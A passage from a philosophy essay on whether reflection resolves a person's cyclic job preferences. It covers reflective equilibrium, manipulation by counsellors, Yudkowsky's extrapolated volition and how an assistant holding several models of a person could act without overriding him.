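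The best reply is that different kinds of reflection will still agree about a great deal. However Mr. S. reflects, he is unlikely to conclude that he should eat bricks or that he would prefer unemployment to a professorship. We can rely on what every reasonable kind of reflection supports and leave the rest undecided. Reflection may then not always produce a full ranking, but transitivity doesn't require one.

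This reply may leave nothing to say about the jobs themselves. Suppose Mr. S. reflects three times, equally carefully, and ranks the jobs A, B, C the first time; B, C, A the second; and C, A, B the third. No pair of jobs is ranked the same way all three times. Taking a majority vote among the rankings wouldn't help either, because it would recreate his cycle, as in Condorcet's voting paradox.

At that point he may have to choose a ranking rather than discover one. Nothing about him yet makes any of these rankings his own, but he can make one his own by adopting it. This is a respectable way to end a cycle, but other people can't do it for him. Even if we could predict that he would adopt A, B, C on a sunny morning and C, A, B on a wet one, neither prediction would show what he wants now.

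### When reflection changes the person

Reflection may also change a person so much that their conclusions no longer represent the person who began. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad arguments, would turn them into an egoist. They may regard this change as brainwashing, even though they would think they had seen the truth once they had read the novel. An idealised self with far more knowledge and intelligence could be even harder to trust, since it might want things that the actual person can't understand.

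Greaves and Lederman note that some theorists require idealised preferences to agree with the person's actual fundamental values, while others allow those values to change. Holding them fixed would protect the altruist. But this approach works only if the person's values are already clear, and Mr. S. is reflecting because he doesn't know how much rank matters to him.

Letting people's values change allows for conversions. In Michael DePaul's radical version of reflective equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, someone may come to reject their initial beliefs completely. Catherine Elgin favours initial commitments by default, but agrees that good reasons can overturn them.

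A promising compromise is to idealise in small steps and let each version of the person approve the next. Mr. S. might learn what an assistant professor's week is like, decide whether that changes anything, and then consider the next fact. But small steps can add up, as they do in a spectrum argument. Each version of him might approve of the next, and the first might still be appalled by the last, so he should compare the final result with his starting point as well as with the step before it.

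Yudkowsky would also give our distant selves more power to stop things than to start them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that they would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that mean nothing to us. He thinks this may be a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to encourage people to fill their lives with them. We could treat an idealised Mr. S. the same way. If he warned us that recording A, B, C would be a mistake, we should hesitate even if we couldn't follow his reasons, but if he told us to record C, B, A for reasons the actual Mr. S. couldn't follow, we should wait.

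### Steering someone's reflection

Someone who helps Mr. S. reflect can also steer him. A counsellor who wanted him to take the full professorship could leave the comparison between A and C until last and settle it by transitivity. Another could call the cycle an embarrassing blunder or a sign of subtle taste.

One warning sign of manipulation is that the counsellor's methods would have worked equally well for any ranking. It isn't proof, because ordinary attachments can form in a similar way. People become fond of the town they grew up in, and their fondness is real even though they would have become just as fond of another town.

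A better safeguard is to have a second counsellor argue for the opposite conclusion and see whether Mr. S. changes his mind again. It also helps to make it easy for people to leave a conflict unchanged. When Nielsen and Rehbeck did this, people left just over a third of conflicts as they were.

Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit on people who help one another. He thinks we should not go beyond what others would readily agree to, because we are too bad at predicting what they would conclude and too fond of interfering "for their own good". If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it".

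Yudkowsky makes an exception for a genie that grants wishes, because he doesn't think the genie helps Fred by granting a wish that will kill him, even if Fred has ignored its warnings. But this exception gives little support for correcting Mr. S. against his will. Mr. S.'s cycle of preferences may cost him some money, and warning him about the dean would deal with most of that risk.

### Keeping the cycle after reflection

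Suppose Mr. S. has heard both counsellors, considered the questions in every order and still holds all three preferences. A defender of transitivity can fairly ask him to think again, since people overlook things, but not indefinitely. If no amount of reflection counts as enough until the cycle disappears, the defender is assuming transitivity rather than showing that reflection leads to it.

A better response is to let him keep his preferences but remind him that he still has to sign a contract. He can adopt a policy for choosing one without revising what he wants. He might take whichever contract he would pick from all three, or draw lots, and then refuse to reopen the question. We can record the policy alongside the cycle. He could later change the policy without changing his preferences among the jobs.

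This response leaves him with preferences that don't determine a single choice, and he may sometimes have to act against one of them. For some people that will be a good reason to revise the cycle, but they have to weigh that drawback themselves against losing a preference they still hold.

### What separates reflection from an override

Applying a rule to someone's preferences isn't an override if they have accepted it. The ways in which reflection can go wrong suggest four conditions for saying that they have:

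- They have seen the reasons on both sides. Someone who has heard only about money pumps knows what a cycle might cost, but not what they would lose by giving up one of their preferences.
- They can reject the rule itself. If transitivity is fixed from the start, they can only choose which preference to give up.
- They can leave the conflict open. Otherwise they may invent a ranking just to finish the task, and we would record judgements that they don't make.
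- They can undo the change. The order of the questions or the influence of a guide may become clear only later.

By this standard, the Ohio experiment gave people more freedom than the Cornell one, where students had no way to defend a cycle.

Undoing a change also requires keeping the original answers. Yudkowsky warns against building one-way steps into the first version of an extrapolation process, because removing a rule later is harder than adding one. Storing only one score for each job is such a step, because the program then can't restore Mr. S.'s cycle if he decides he was right the first time. Storing his three preferences next to the ranking would avoid the problem and require almost no extra storage.

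The conditions don't rule out formulas. If Mr. S. understands that least squares would rank the jobs C, B, A, reversing two of his preferences, and still asks us to use it, we aren't overriding him. He may also ask a friend to choose. But accepting a formula for one decision doesn't mean he has agreed to let it govern all his other preferences.

An AI that only predicts Mr. S.'s reflection can't fully meet the conditions, because he hasn't yet accepted or rejected anything. It could come closer by showing him the predicted ranking and the reasons for it before acting. Arbital points out a drawback of such checks when the values are everyone's. If the ancient Greeks had built a system to extrapolate humanity's wishes and looked at the result, they might have rejected it for its lack of glorious deaths in battle. This is a serious worry about letting a few people veto a plan for everyone, but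 it has less force when Mr. S. is checking a claim about what he wants.

### Acting on several models of one person

If several rankings remain after reflection, an AI could keep them as separate models of what the person wants instead of picking one. Suppose an assistant has three models of Mr. S., which rank his job offers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, and all put unemployment last. The assistant can then reject any plan that would leave him without a job, keep the three offers open for as long as possible, and ask him what he thinks. If the offers are about to lapse and the assistant can't reach him, every model supports accepting one of them.

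Swapping contracts needs more care, because an assistant that followed the majority of its models would have the same cyclic preferences as Mr. S. and could pay the dean for a series of swaps that led back to the contract it started with. It could avoid this by paying for a swap only when every model ranks the new contract higher, since unanimous rankings, like agreement among several utility functions, can't form a cycle. But the assistant would then keep whichever contract it happened to accept first, so the timing of the offers would decide Mr. S.'s career.

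Requiring unanimity also lets any single model block a decision. If one absurd model ranked unemployment above every job, the assistant could not rely on agreement to accept any job. Someone has to decide which models to keep, and that decision could bring back the override that the models were meant to avoid. A reasonable test is whether Mr. S. recognises a model as a view he might reach through reflection that meets the four conditions. He could also choose the rule for cases where the remaining models disagree.

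If that rule selects A, the assistant should record that it accepted A for him, not that he prefers A to the other two. The assistant's behaviour can be consistent even if his preferences are not, because any course of action fits some transitive ranking of complete histories, such as one that ranks what the assistant actually did first and everything else equal. A perfectly consistent assistant could therefore help Mr. S. spend a year in each post, if that turned out to be what he wanted.
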